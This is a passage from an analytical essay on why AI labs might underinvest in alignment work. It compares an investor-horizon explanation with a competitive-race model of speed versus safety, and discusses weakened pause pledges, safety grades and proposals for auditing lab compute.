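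Labs may also be buying compute simply because they need it. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of AI models. Use of the service grew from 2.2 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, in January 2025 to 483 trillion in September 2026. OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's use and may have gained customers from other services, so total use may not have grown as fast. But compute spending that grows three- or fourfold a year, as You estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, doesn't look excessive compared with the growth on OpenRouter.

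Research needs more compute for a similar reason. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI tools make researchers four times as productive, the last unit of compute becomes about 2.1 times as valuable, because there are more good ideas to test. If the price of compute and the value of progress stay the same, the lab should quadruple its compute. A company with a w of zero would do the same, so rapid growth in compute is not by itself evidence of signalling.

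### A race in which nothing is hidden

Labs might neglect alignment because they are racing each other, even if investors could see all their work. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies trying to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster.

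A simpler race, which is an illustration and not their model, shows why hidden information isn't necessary. Two labs each divide their resources between speed and safety, and everyone can see how. A lab's chance of winning is its share of the two labs' total spending on speed. The winner's system is safe with a probability equal to the share of its resources that it spent on safety. A safe system is worth 100 to the winner, and an unsafe one is worth nothing. If one lab spends a share x on speed and the other spends y, the first lab's expected payoff is

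100 × x/(x + y) × (1 − x).

When one lab spends a third on speed, the other does best to do the same, and each has an expected payoff of 33. If both spent only 10%, each would still win half the time, and their expected payoffs would rise to 45. But if one lab spent 10%, the other could raise its own expected payoff to 54 by spending 23%, so neither can rely on the other to hold back.

With n labs, each spends (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of its resources on speed.

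| Number of labs | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 44% | 56% |
| 10 | 47% | 53% |

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that more competitors lead to more speed and less safety. With enough competitors, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that this happens because a disaster would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

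In their model, more resources for every company always speed up the race, but when there are few companies, they can also lower the risk, because each company can put more into both speed and safety. The same growth in compute could therefore help or harm alignment work, depending on how many rivals a lab has.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), another paper by Gan, treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar result and measures how much different causes contribute to the pressure to race. One cause is that each lab bears only part of the harm it may do to everyone. Hidden information can still make a race worse. In a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh that Gan describes, labs find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can't see each other's capabilities. The information in that model is hidden from rivals, whereas in the share price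 argument it is hidden from investors.

Many observations fit both explanations. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the closing of safety teams at major labs as evidence that the labs are giving up safety for speed, but a lab that cut work its investors couldn't see would close the same teams. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* recounts Dario Amodei telling *Fortune* that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure, but that pressure could come from investors, customers or rivals.

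According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems came close to specified danger thresholds. Anthropic's commitment was central to its safety policy. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West describes this commitment as a promise to stop building models the company could not control.

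These promises were public, so a lab that neglected only what outsiders couldn't see would have had no reason to weaken them, and would probably have kept them for show. But in a race, a promise to stop sets a lab back more than any other kind of safety measure. Investors could also have wanted the change if they feared that a pause would reduce revenue, but then the lab would be responding to something investors can easily see.

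The institute's grades are less useful for this question because a low grade doesn't show that spending has fallen, or why. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Safety against existential risks was the weakest category across the industry. Seven reviewers judged 37 indicators, mostly using public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, and a company can raise its grade by publishing more without doing more safety work. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral objects that the method penalises companies that let others download and adapt their models.

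Changes that affect investors but not rivals, or rivals but not investors, would separate the two explanations better.

| What happens | If short horizons and hidden work are the cause | If the race is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A close rival leaves the race | Little change in alignment work | More alignment work |
| Managers become free to sell their shares, so w rises | Less alignment work that investors can't see | Little change |
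| Investors become able to verify and value alignment work | More alignment work | Little change, unless rivals respond |
| A lab has to cut safety work | It cuts work that outsiders can't see | It cuts work that delays new models, whether or not outsiders see it |

Anthropic's share sale could provide such a test. Companies usually bar managers and staff from selling for some months after the first sale of shares, so a researcher could compare alignment work just before and just after that period ends. The end date is usually known in advance and has little to do with what rivals are doing. The researcher would need internal company figures, though, and managers who expect to sell might start changing their plans before the period ends.

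Publishing alignment spending would be a less decisive test, because it could also slow the race. In the example with two labs, if one can prove that it will spend only 30% on speed, the other does best to spend about 32% instead of 33%. Both then expect slightly more than before: 34 for the first lab and 35 for the second, instead of 33 each. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that credible commitments have this benefit. If alignment work rose after labs began to publish reliable figures, the cause could be how investors responded or how rivals did.

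Outsiders may soon be able to check more. Anthropic describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside it and monitor figures like the 6%.

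In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the compute that goes into capability research by having every lab log what it uses its chips for, have the log audited, and publish the totals. They think thorough audits could keep the error to about 6%, even if labs tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to tell whether capability research uses 66% of a lab's compute or 20%, the shares in their example. It would be far too rough to check a safety share that is only about 6% of research compute.

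Auditors would also have to decide what counts as safety work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider the boundary too blurred to classify all work perfectly, and would count doubtful cases as capability research. This makes it harder for a lab to disguise capability research as safety work. But if a law limited the compute labs could use for capability research, any alignment work that auditors put in that category would have to compete for that compute, and the rule itself could crowd out alignment work.
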